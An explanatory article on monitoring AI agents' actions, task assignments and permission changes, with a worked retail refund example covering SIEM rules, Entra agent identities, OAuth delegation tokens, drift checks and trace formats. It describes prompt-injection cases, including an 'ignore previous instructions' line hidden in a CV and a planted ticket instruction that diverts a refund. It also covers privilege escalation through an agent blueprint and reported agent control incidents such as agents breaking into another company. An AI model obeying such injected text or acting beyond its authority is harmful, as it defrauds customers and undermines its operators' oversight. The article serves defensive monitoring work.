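# Real-time security monitoring of AI agents' actions, task assignments and permission changes

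## What there is to watch when software agents act for an organisation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like run a command, query a database, send an email or pay out a refund. Organisations give these agents accounts, credentials and jobs, and their security teams then need to notice when an agent does something it shouldn't. They can watch three streams of records, which cover the agent's actions, task assignments and permission changes. A task assignment is when a person, a schedule or another agent gives the agent something to do. A permission change is any event that widens, narrows or transfers what the agent may do, such as a new role, credential or tool. Monitoring counts as real-time when a person or a program reads these records soon enough to step in.

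### The model, the harness and the loop

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the company behind a large platform for sharing AI models, describes the model as a component that takes text in and puts text out, with no memory between calls. The model can only request that a command be run, by writing a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. The harness reads the request, runs the command and passes the result back to the model.

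*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final message or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. A run is everything from the assignment to the finish. A trace is the ordered record of a run, including its model calls, tool calls and results.

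The arrangement mostly suits a security team, since each tool call reaches the harness as a structured request that software can record or refuse. However, while Codex runs its built-in command tool inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment with limits on files and network access, tools from outside servers run without one and, according to Bolin, must enforce their own limits. Those servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation, so an agent can gain an ability without an administrator changing anything.

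The agent's closing message is also not a safe guide to what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. By Hugging Face's definition, a sub-agent has its own model and instructions, works independently, and returns a result without the calling agent needing to know how it was produced. A sub-agent can also call further sub-agents. The delegation chain is the sequence from the person who made the original request, through each agent, to the one that acted.

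Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that ordinary programs lack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, but programmers can fix it with queries that keep commands and data separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a clean fix, because a model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no separation between commands and data.

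Attackers can write text that an agent will read if it handles customers' tickets, and a successful attacker can use the agent to do anything it is permitted to do. David C advises logging enough to detect this, perhaps including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Failed tool calls are also worth monitoring, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right.

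### A support agent and its three records

Take an invented retailer with a customer-support agent that looks up accounts and issues refunds. Its tools resemble those in a worked example from Anthropic: one verifies the customer's identity, one processes a refund of up to $100, one sends a confirmation. A second agent sorts incoming tickets and passes them on. On one December day the retailer's systems write these records, the first of them for an action:

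```
time       2026-12-03 14:07:22 UTC
type       action
agent      support-agent-07
run        r-58213
tool       process_refund
arguments  account=A-77120  amount=640.00 USD
result     success
```

This one is for the task assignment behind it:

```
time          2026-12-03 14:06:51 UTC
type          task_assignment
run           r-58213
assigned_by   ticket-sorter-02
assigned_to   support-agent-07
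requested_by  customer, account A-20417
task          resolve complaint about late parcel
```

And this is a permission change from the same morning:

```
time        2026-12-03 11:32:10 UTC
type        permission_change
agent       support-agent-07
changed_by  j.ortiz (administrator)
change      refund limit 100.00 -> 1000.00 USD
approval    none
```

Almost nobody would worry about any one of these three records on its own. The refund used valid credentials and was under the current limit, the agent is meant to deal with late parcels, and administrators do change limits. Together, the records show that the agent received a complaint about one account and paid $640 into another, about two and a half hours after somebody raised its limit tenfold without an approval. The cause might be a software fault, a hidden instruction in the ticket or a dishonest administrator. But nobody would know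 to look for a cause without the run number and the agent's name, which link the three records.

### How a log event becomes an alert

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) would handle such a case. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Best practices for setting up a SOC* describes a central team that collects security data from across an organisation, rates the severity of threats, investigates incidents, contains the damage and supports recovery. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post by David S for the British centre, describes the basic process, in which the system takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to sort through.

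The $640 refund would follow roughly this path. The refund tool writes a log line, which the SIEM collects and translates into a common format. This translation is easy to get wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) mentions sources that use different names for the same field, and logs that come from different time zones. The SIEM then applies a rule, which might match any refund above $100 within a day of a change to the agent's limit. It may also compare the event with a baseline, a description of normal or approved behaviour. A match produces an alert, and an analyst opens the ticket, sees the wrong account number and suspends the agent's credentials. Some organisations automate the suspension with response software that follows a prewritten playbook.

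The Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that rules that are too insensitive miss real incidents, while rules that fire too readily, over too many logs, produce so many false positives that analysts overlook important alerts or get to them late. It considers the second failure more common, because security teams prefer to collect too much. Incomplete coverage is a separate problem. If an organisation collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, its SIEM can't detect what happens on the other two. A retailer has the same gap if it logs its support agent but not its ticket-sorting agent.

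### Why agents fit this machinery badly

Security operations centres (SOCs) developed around monitoring people, who vary in what they do but are slow, and fixed programs, which are fast but do much the same thing every time. Agents are hard to monitor mainly because they are as fast as programs and as variable as people.

The Australian Signals Directorate produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, warns that agents can outpace human monitoring altogether. If an analyst opens an alert after twenty minutes, the run that triggered it may have ended eighteen minutes earlier.

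Misuse is harder to detect when an agent acts with valid credentials. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. Each action carries a trusted identity, so no alert fires and the audit log looks legitimate. In another scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both. The action record alone would show only a permitted deletion, and the sign of misuse is that the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group.

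Agents can also respond to identical prompts with different actions, partly because the model's output has a random element and partly because its context and surroundings change. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success at a task will succeed in three out of three attempts only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). Unusual behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. In one flight-booking test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, but gave the user a better result. A monitor that measured distance from the expected path could easily have flagged that run. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reported in November that the inability to establish baselines was complicating companies' efforts to secure their agents.

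The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may start secondary tasks and sub-agents that operators can't always see, and that tools may act outside the monitored boundary. When several agents work on the same job and the result is wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error.

Automated service accounts were using valid credentials at machine speed long before AI agents. By 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate was also advising organisations to detect intruders who use only a system's own legitimate tools by establishing a baseline of normal behaviour and looking for departures from it. The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. That seems right for agents' speed and use of valid credentials. It is less convincing for the variation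 in their behaviour, which makes a baseline less reliable.

### What governments have asked for

Much of the monitoring advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies to the retailer's three records. They advise operators to log changes to identities and privileges and audit them regularly for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration, which would catch the tenfold limit. They also advise operators to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Here, that means checking whether a payment to A-77120 is relevant to a complaint about A-20417.

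The agencies also want operators to monitor the agent's internal processes, not only its inputs and outputs. These processes include its reasoning, its use of memory and the decisions it makes between the customer's message and the refund. Organisations may not hold all of that in readable form. In the Codex records that Bolin describes, the model's reasoning appears as a summary with an attached encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers decrypt.

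Finally, the agencies ask for several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the support agent reported an $84 refund while the payment system logged $640, a monitor that read only the agent's report would miss the discrepancy. To protect the evidence, the agencies also say that agents should have no write access to logs and that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. They add that agents should not modify their own privileges, and that delegations need an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

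The agencies give no detection rates or costs for anything they recommend here. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and handling refunds is arguably not one of them.

Australia has gone further for its own public service. DTA (2026), the government's Digital Transformation Agency, published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June. Under criterion AGT.8.1, government agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. DTA lists what this may include: sequences of actions, exchanges between agents, failed tool calls, token use (the volume of text a model processes), changes in constraints and authorisations. "May" is doing some work there. The duty is to monitor, and the choice of signals stays with each agency. Agencies must also assign human accountability for agents' decisions|DTA

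Organisations must give each agent a unique identity and, as DTA specifies, prevent agents from assigning access to themselves. A "control tower", a central view of which agents are running and their risks and costs, is recommended but not required.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The paper's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to those that deploy them. Two concern detection: monitoring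 for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that long reasoning chains and large amounts of context produce very large logs, and that the contents are often "repetitive, loosely structured, or superfluous to effective oversight". Resending earlier text causes some of the repetition. Codex, as Bolin explains, sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a log that stores every request in full holds 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 steps' worth of text after n steps. For a 200-step run, that is 20,100 steps' worth, against 200 for a log that stores only the new text each time. The shorter log loses nothing, provided it also records when the harness replaces old messages with a summary, as Codex does in long conversations. It takes less storage, but an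 analyst still has to read 200 steps with no indication of which one matters.

Practitioners disagree about where the useful record comes from and who or what should read it. Some would extend existing identity monitoring, treating each agent as an account whose permissions and sign-ins the SOC can watch. Others hold that only a record from inside the agent's harness can show the task alongside the action. Those who trust the agent's software less watch from the operating system and the network, where a compromised agent has less chance to tamper with the evidence. Some would have a second language model, a monitor model, read each trace and judge whether the run is harmful or off task. Others would focus on inline checks, which must finish before a risky action can run, because an alert about a refund, for example, comes after the money has been sent.

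## The view that agents should be monitored as identities, starting with their permissions

Most organisations already log every sign-in and every change to an account's rights, and their analysts have years of practice with those logs. Supporters of identity monitoring would treat an agent as one more account. The directory or cloud platform writes the logs, so an agent that gains a new role by following a hidden instruction can't keep the change out of them. Security teams also need few new tools. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that agents' sign-in and activity records in Microsoft's directory have the same format as those of ordinary applications, and a SOC can monitor them in much the same way.

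Permissions are a good place to start because they change rarely and each change is either authorized or not. A support agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a morning but have its permissions changed only twice in a year. An analyst can judge a new permission to issue refunds mostly by finding out whether somebody approved it, while judging a tool call requires knowing what is normal for the agent, which companies struggle to establish.

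All of this depends on the agent having its own account, and many agents don't have one. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people commonly giving agents their personal credentials. The log then shows the person's name, so an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent deleted a file. Other agents use API keys, fixed strings that let anyone who has them call a service. A key doesn't prove who is calling, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs.

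### How an agent gets its own account

Many companies keep their staff and application accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory that Entra Agent ID extends to agents. Compass Security (2026), a security-testing firm, spent about two weeks probing how Entra Agent ID works.

A developer first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and permissions that agents of one kind will need. When an organisation adopts the blueprint, Entra creates a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint within that organisation and can create any number of agent identities, the accounts that agents work under. Microsoft gives each identity a unique identifier and lets the organisation record a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent, whom the SOC can contact in an incident. An owner has more power than a sponsor. In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint's owners could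 change its credentials, while sponsors could only add more sponsors.

The agent identity has no password or key, so the blueprint first presents its own credential to Entra. This may be a secret (a random string much like a password), a certificate, or a federated credential, which relies on a login at another trusted system. Entra returns an exchange token for one particular agent. The agent identity presents this token and receives an access token, a signed digital pass to one service, such as the company's email. In Compass Security's demonstration, the access token lasted 599 seconds, so a thief would have had less than ten minutes to use it.

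A thief who steals the blueprint's credential can use every agent identity made from that blueprint, including, as Datadog points out, those in other companies' directories. A SOC that watches only the agents' own accounts is therefore watching the wrong object for stolen or added credentials.

Systems outside Microsoft's products can do similar work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

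### A token that names both the user and the agent

An agent usually acts for somebody, and its access token can identify both of them. The method comes from OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an application may access your account. RFC 8693, an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, defines how to exchange one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent's token looks just like the user's, from delegation, in which the token shows that the agent is acting for the user.

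At the retailer, the exchange could go like this. A customer signs in, and the website gets a token for account A-20417. The ticket-sorting agent exchanges that for a token with its own name added. The support agent then sends the login server two tokens, the customer's (now with the sorter's name in it) as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and asks for access to the refund service. The server verifies both, checks whether this agent may act for this customer, and issues a new token with these contents:

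```
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "customer-A-20417",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "iat": 1796306820,
  "exp": 1796307420,
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent-07",
    "act": { "sub": "ticket-sorter-02" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, here the customer. The "act" claim identifies the agent acting now, and the "act" inside it identifies the agent that had the job before. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since 1970, ten minutes apart.

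A refund service that received this token could have refused the $640 payment, since the token is for A-20417 and the money went to A-77120. But OAuth doesn't supply a rule that compares the two, so somebody has to write it. The token helps the SOC only if the refund service also copies both names into its log.

Longer chains are harder to control. Under RFC 8693, services must base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The ticket sorter's name would help an investigator, but it wouldn't limit what the support agent can do. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats delegation from agent to agent to agent as an open question, and tells companies that depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer". The Transaction Tokens specification, which NIST mentions as one to follow, is meant to carry the authorisation down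 the chain and narrow it at each handover.

### Where each kind of permission change appears

Sentinel is Microsoft's SIEM. *Control 3.9*, an unofficial guide to setting it up for agents, lists separate connectors for Entra's sign-in and audit logs and for operations on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Entra logs arrive only after an administrator turns on the diagnostic settings. Directory changes go into the AuditLogs table, sign-ins by applications and agents into AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs, and changes to cloud resources into AzureActivity.

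| Permission change | Where to look | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | AuditLogs, "Add member to role"; AzureActivity for roles on cloud resources | Rights that arrive through a group, which produce a group event instead |
| User or administrator consent to an application | AuditLogs, "Consent to application", and the events for each grant | How dangerous the listed permissions are |
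| New secret | AuditLogs, "Update application – Certificates and secrets management" | Secrets on a blueprint that another company manages |
| New tool connection | CopilotActivity for plug-ins to Microsoft's Copilot; otherwise the harness's configuration | A tool that somebody adds on a laptop, with no directory record |
| Change of owner | AuditLogs, "Add owner to application" or "Add owner to service principal" | What the new owner can reach through the blueprint |
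| Permission inherited from a blueprint or another agent | Changes to the blueprint and consent on its principal; for another agent, the login server's record of the token exchange | Any change on the agent's own entry |

Inherited permissions are the easiest of these to overlook. An agent inherits a permission when the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has consented to it on the blueprint principal. The permission then appears in the agent's tokens but, as Compass Security found, not in the agent's own directory entry. An analyst who looks up the agent may see no permissions and conclude that it is harmless.

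A company that uses somebody else's blueprint also gets no event when the publisher, or an intruder at the publisher, adds a secret to it. Datadog suggests searching the sign-in records for entries where the agent type is "agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal" and the credential type is "clientSecret". This search finds blueprints that have signed in with a secret, but misses any secret that an attacker has added but not yet used.

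A permission's name is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 services, and Entra blocked 97 of them. The block covers Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets its holder alter any application's entry in the directory, but not Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still lets its holder add credentials to those applications. A rule copied from Microsoft's list of blocked permissions would miss the second one.

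One of the firm's demonstrations shows why these records are useful. The testers played an attacker who had taken over the account of a blueprint's owner. They added a secret to the blueprint, used it to sign in as one of the blueprint's agents, and found that the agent could assign directory roles. They used that permission to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra. Microsoft does not let an agent hold that role, but this agent could still assign it to a person.

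The demonstration's timestamps show that 7 minutes and 45 seconds passed between the new secret and the new Global Administrator. The audit log would normally record both changes, and the sign-in log would record the step between them. A SOC with an alert on new blueprint secrets might have stopped the attack if someone had acted on the alert within about seven minutes.

In the other demonstration, an administrator follows a link and consents to an outside company's blueprint. The attacker, who controls the blueprint, creates a new agent in the victim's directory, inherits the permissions the administrator just approved, and adds a credential to one of the victim's existing applications. The consent is the best place to catch the attack, because every later step uses rights the administrator granted.

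SOCs should also monitor the people who manage agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reported in April that a role meant only for managing agents let its holders take over other applications' accounts. In Compass Security's June tests, holders of that role could still perform every action tried against a blueprint, including adding credentials.

For much of 2026, Microsoft's detection of suspicious agents was less advanced than its logging. According to a Microsoft article that Datadog quoted in July, all risk detections for agents were offline. By November, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) listed risk scoring, owners and sign-in logs among the features of an agent's identity. Some of the monitoring features need an extra licence. Sentinel can also take in CopilotActivity, which covers use of Microsoft's Copilot assistants,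 and CloudAppEvents, which Microsoft describes as the place to look for malicious prompts. Neither replaces the audit log for monitoring permission changes.

### Comparing live permissions with an approved register

Alerts on log events catch permission changes as they happen, but they miss permissions that an administrator granted before logging began and those gained in ways no alert rule covers. A drift check instead compares what each agent can do now with a register of approved permissions.

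For an Entra agent, the calculation is roughly:

```
live       = direct grants
             + rights from roles and groups
             + (permissions the blueprint lets agents inherit
                AND permissions consented on its principal)

unapproved = live - register
missing    = register - live
```

Anything in "unapproved" needs an explanation, while entries in "missing" are usually harmless but may mean that the register is out of date. Microsoft Defender has an inventory of agents and their configurations, and a team can get the live data by querying its AgentsInfo table. Compass Security's free tool EntraFalcon also works out inherited permissions and runs 17 automated checks on agents and blueprints.

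The live permissions data can still be incomplete. In the firm's tests, every blueprint principal received the right to create new agents, even when neither the administrators' portal nor Microsoft's API showed it. So the register should list the agents themselves, and the check should treat an unlisted agent as drift even if its permissions look harmless.

A midnight comparison will miss a right that an administrator grants at nine in the morning and removes at five. It makes sense to run the check after every relevant log event and keep the nightly comparison for changes that were not logged. The register also needs protection. If the administrator who raised the retailer's refund limit can also edit the register, they can hide the change from the check.

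### A support agent that joins the wrong group

Suppose the retailer has a second support agent, support-agent-09, which can look up accounts but can't issue refunds. On 4 December an administrator wants it to read the returns team's shared mailbox and adds it to the team's group. Entra writes something like this:

```
time          2026-12-04 09:15:40 UTC
table         AuditLogs
activity      Add member to group
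initiated_by  k.mensah (administrator)
target        support-agent-09
group         returns-team
```

Nothing in the record mentions refunds. But the refund service accepts requests from any member of returns-team, because the people in that team have always issued refunds. An alert on role assignments doesn't fire, since nobody assigned a role. The drift check, which runs after the group event, finds this:

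```
live        accounts.read, mailbox.read, refunds.create
register    accounts.read, mailbox.read
unapproved  refunds.create
```

The check can get this right only if somebody has recorded what membership of returns-team allows in the refund service, because that rule is in the service's settings, not in the directory. A blunter method is to register each agent's groups and raise an alert on any group that isn't listed. This would produce more false alarms, but it would have worked here without anyone knowing the refund rule.

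The reverse order is harder to detect. If the agent has been in the group for months and somebody then gives the group refund rights, the log event identifies the group but no agents. The check therefore has to recalculate the rights of every agent in the group and in any group nested inside it.

At 09:24 the analyst reaches the agent's sponsor, who confirms that the agent needed only the mailbox. The analyst removes the agent from the group and gives it direct access to the mailbox. But the agent had fetched a token for the refund service at 09:22, while it was still a member, and the token is valid until 09:32. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so the refund service would accept this one for another eight minutes. An agent that made one payment every two seconds could make 240 payments in that time.

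### Passing a revocation to other systems

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has two standards that deal with this gap. Its Shared Signals Framework lets one system send security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of those events mean.

In the retailer's case, the refund service subscribes to events from the login server. The subscription sets which events are sent and whether the login server pushes them or the refund service collects them. When the analyst removes the agent from the group, the login server sends a signed message that identifies the agent and the type of event. CAEP has event types for a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in a token's claims, and the last of these fits a lost group membership. The refund service matches the message to the agent's token and refuses the next payment.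 This can happen within seconds if the login server pushes events.

CAEP lets each receiving service decide how to respond to an event. A service that ignores the event will keep accepting the old token, as will any service that never subscribed. Someone also has to decide to revoke access before the signal is sent. According to Datadog, in July administrators could disable an Entra agent only by hand in the admin centre, which may take longer than sending the signal.

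### Google's detectors for agents that misuse their access

Google Cloud uses the same kind of log to detect a different problem, the suspicious use of permissions an agent already has. Its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes two groups of detectors for agents on its Agent Runtime service. Runtime detectors watch the programs running in the agent's environment. Control-plane detectors read logs, mostly the cloud platform's audit logs, and are on by default.

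One control-plane detector flags an agent's account when it checks its own roles and permissions. Google rates the finding as low severity if the platform allowed the request and high if the platform refused it. The low rating seems sensible because a developer's test might well make an agent look up its own permissions, but an attacker who has just taken control of the agent would also want to know what it can do. Other detectors produce low-severity findings when an agent fetches an account token from the platform's metadata server or makes an unauthorised call to an outside project.

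The default severity is high mainly for actions that move data out of the organisation, such as when an agent copies data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to an outside table, or exports a live database to an outside or public storage location. An attempt to reach BigQuery data behind a protected boundary gets a low rating, perhaps because the boundary has already blocked the attempt.

These detectors were still in preview in the May 2026 version of the document, and they cover only agents on Google's own runtime. Some also depend on logs that customers may not have. For example, the self-investigation detector reads the data-access logs for Google's permission system, which customers generally have to switch on. A company that hasn't done so could enable the detector and never get a finding from it.

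### What NIST has settled so far

NIST has set a direction on agent identity but has not yet produced a tested design. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They planned to end with a practice guide based on commercial products in the centre's laboratories. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources.

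The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which still called the demonstration project "planned". Meanwhile, NIST has published guidance in smaller pieces. The August post recommends unique identities for agents and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*), and they apply to access by people and software generally.

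In the February paper, Booth and colleagues ask several questions that a SOC would like answered, including how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie an agent's action back to a person's authorisation. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that identity systems cannot yet deliver the fine-grained results that people expect from them.

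### Misuse that needs no new permission

An agent can do a lot of harm with the permissions it already has. Suppose an administrator properly approved support-agent-07's $1,000 refund limit, and a hidden instruction then led the agent to pay $640 into the wrong account. The sign-in would be normal, the token would be valid, and the drift check would find nothing. The compromised procurement agent in the six agencies' scenario would look just as normal.

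Several readers raised this problem in comments under NIST's August post. One argued that even if every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, an organisation can still lose track of whether an agent is doing what it was originally authorised to do. Another wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

Supporters of identity monitoring can reply that the permission was too broad. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry much finer limits, such as one refund of up to $84 to account A-20417. If the agent then followed the hidden instruction, its request would be refused and the refusal would stand out in the log. This works only if something other than the agent sets the limit before the agent reads the customer's message. A retailer can do that for refunds because its order system records what the parcel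 cost.

Least privilege, the smallest set of rights that will do the job, is much harder to establish when the job is open-ended. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable". A coding agent, for example, may need to read almost any file in a project. If it can read only the files somebody predicted it would need, it will often stop to ask for more, and people who see too many such requests start to approve them without reading them.

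The other part of the reply is that misuse often goes beyond the permissions an agent started with. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential while pursuing a goal. A sign-in with that credential may come from a machine where the account has never appeared, which a SOC can detect with the rules it already uses for stolen passwords. This is a good reason to run identity monitoring on every agent, and it takes little extra work where the logs are already being collected.

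Monitoring permission changes doesn't help when an agent can do harm with the permissions it already has. For example, an assistant might have permission to read a manager's email and send replies. A hidden instruction in a message could get it to forward a contract to an outside address. The register lists both reading and sending as permitted, and the manager writes to outside addresses every day. To detect the problem, an analyst would need to know what the manager had asked the assistant to do, which the directory doesn't record.

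## The view that the agent's own record is needed to see tasks as well as actions

In the case of the forwarded contract, the mail server logged only a permitted email. The harness handled everything else an investigator would want to see. It gave the model the manager's request, then the message with the hidden line, and then ran the tool call that sent the contract. Supporters of recording inside the agent argue that no other software handles the task, the material the agent read and the action in the order they occurred.

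In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, asks for records that link the task to the tool calls, authorisation decisions, data access, messages between agents and final actions. Goli argues that without a record of what the agent read, investigators can reconstruct what it did but can't reliably establish what influenced it.

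Other systems hold parts of this evidence. At the retailer, the ticketing system stores the complaint and the payment system stores the refund. An analyst might be able to match them by time if the agent handles one ticket at a time. But if support-agent-07 has forty conversations open when the $640 refund is issued, the timestamps won't show which complaint it was for. The harness can label both the complaint and the refund with the run number, because it started the run and carried out the call. It can also record what the agent looked up in between, which neither of the other systems would have.

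### How a trace is built

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for reporting software activity. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. Each span includes the ID of the trace it belongs to, and every span except the first also includes the ID of its parent span, so a program can assemble the spans into a tree.

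OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out names for the operations and fields that agents have in common. For the $640 refund, the trace might look like this, with span names in the patterns that Honeycomb, a company that sells trace-analysis tools, lists in its documentation:

```
invoke_agent ticket-sorter-02
  chat model-x
  invoke_agent support-agent-07
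    chat model-x
    execute_tool look_up_account
    chat model-x
    execute_tool process_refund
```

The second "invoke_agent" line records the hand-off. Honeycomb advises having the calling agent emit this span and the called agent then record its own work under its own name. The span for support-agent-07 would have "invoke_agent" in the field `gen_ai.operation.name` and the agent's name in `gen_ai.agent.name`. Other fields hold the agent's identifier and version (`gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version`), the conversation (`gen_ai.conversation.id`), the model and the number of tokens.

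These names can still change because the conventions have the status "Development". Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing tools not to switch to the newer names by default. Two agents at the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a SIEM rule written for one would miss the other without producing an error.

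The bigger gap for a security team is that the trace can leave out the task. The trace above shows that the ticket sorter called the support agent, which issued a refund. It doesn't show that the complaint was about a late parcel, because the field for the conversation, `gen_ai.input.messages`, is off by default. None of the conventions' fields for invoking an agent record who asked, on whose authority, or until when. *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, from a small software project called PlexusOne, lists tasks and hand-offs as missing from the conventions and proposes fields for both. It also lists workflows that span several agents, which OpenTelemetry has since added.

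### What AgentTrace records

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that records a run on three "surfaces".

The operational surface covers calls within the agent's own code. At start-up, AgentTrace replaces the agent's public methods with wrappers. Each wrapper records the method's name and a summary of its arguments, runs the original method, then records how long it took and what it returned, or the error if it failed.

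The cognitive surface covers the prompts sent to the model and its replies, along with any written reasoning, plans or reflections that the software can find in the output by looking for markers or named fields.

The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems, including web services, databases and files. AgentTrace gets most of these records by patching common Python libraries while the agent runs. For example, a database query produces a span with the query and the number of rows, even if the developer wrote no logging code.

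For the $640 refund, the operational record would show a call to process_refund with account A-77120. The cognitive record might contain a plan to pay a "partner's account" mentioned in the ticket, and the contextual record would show the request to the payment service. All three share trace and span identifiers, so an analyst can match them. If the call specified $84 but the outgoing request was for $640, the analyst would look for the fault between the call and the request.

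The cognitive record is the least reliable of the three surfaces. A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to an action, and some providers don't release all of it, as with the encrypted block in Codex's records. The other two surfaces record what the software did, regardless of what the model wrote.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low and its logs as a basis for real-time risk detection, but they report no measurements of either. They designed it to keep the agent running when logging fails, with a local file as a fallback. That suits a support desk that has to stay open, but a security team would also want an alert when an agent's spans stop arriving.

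### What a task-assignment record needs

AgentTrace's common fields identify the agent and the trace, but there is no separate field for the assignment. A fuller version of the retailer's task record could look like this:

```
task_id        t-90412
run            r-58213
assigned_at    2026-12-03 14:06:51 UTC
expires_at     2026-12-03 14:36:51 UTC
requested_by   customer, account A-20417
authority      refund policy v12 (owner: returns manager)
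assigned_by    ticket-sorter-02
assigned_to    support-agent-07
task           resolve complaint about late parcel
limits         account A-20417 only; one refund, max 84.00 USD
tools          look_up_account, process_refund, send_confirmation
parent_task    t-90411
sub_tasks      none
```

The requester and the authority need separate fields because they are often different people. A customer can ask for a refund but can't authorise one. A nightly job has no requester when it runs, so its authority is whoever approved the schedule. The limits express the authority in a form a program can check. The expiry time matters when an agent crashes and resumes its old work the next morning, because a person may already have paid the customer.

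An analyst can rebuild the delegation chain by following the parent task field upwards to the original request. Here the parent task, t-90411, is the ticket sorter's own job, and its record would identify the customer's ticket as the origin. If the ticket sorter turns out to be compromised, the analyst can follow the sub-task field downwards to find every agent the sorter set to work. A delegation token can carry the agents' names along the same chain, but it doesn't normally carry the task.

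An agent can use a single user approval several times when it retries or delegates a step, or resumes after a crash. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend storing each approval and its use count outside the prompt. This should prevent an agent from issuing the same refund twice on one approval.

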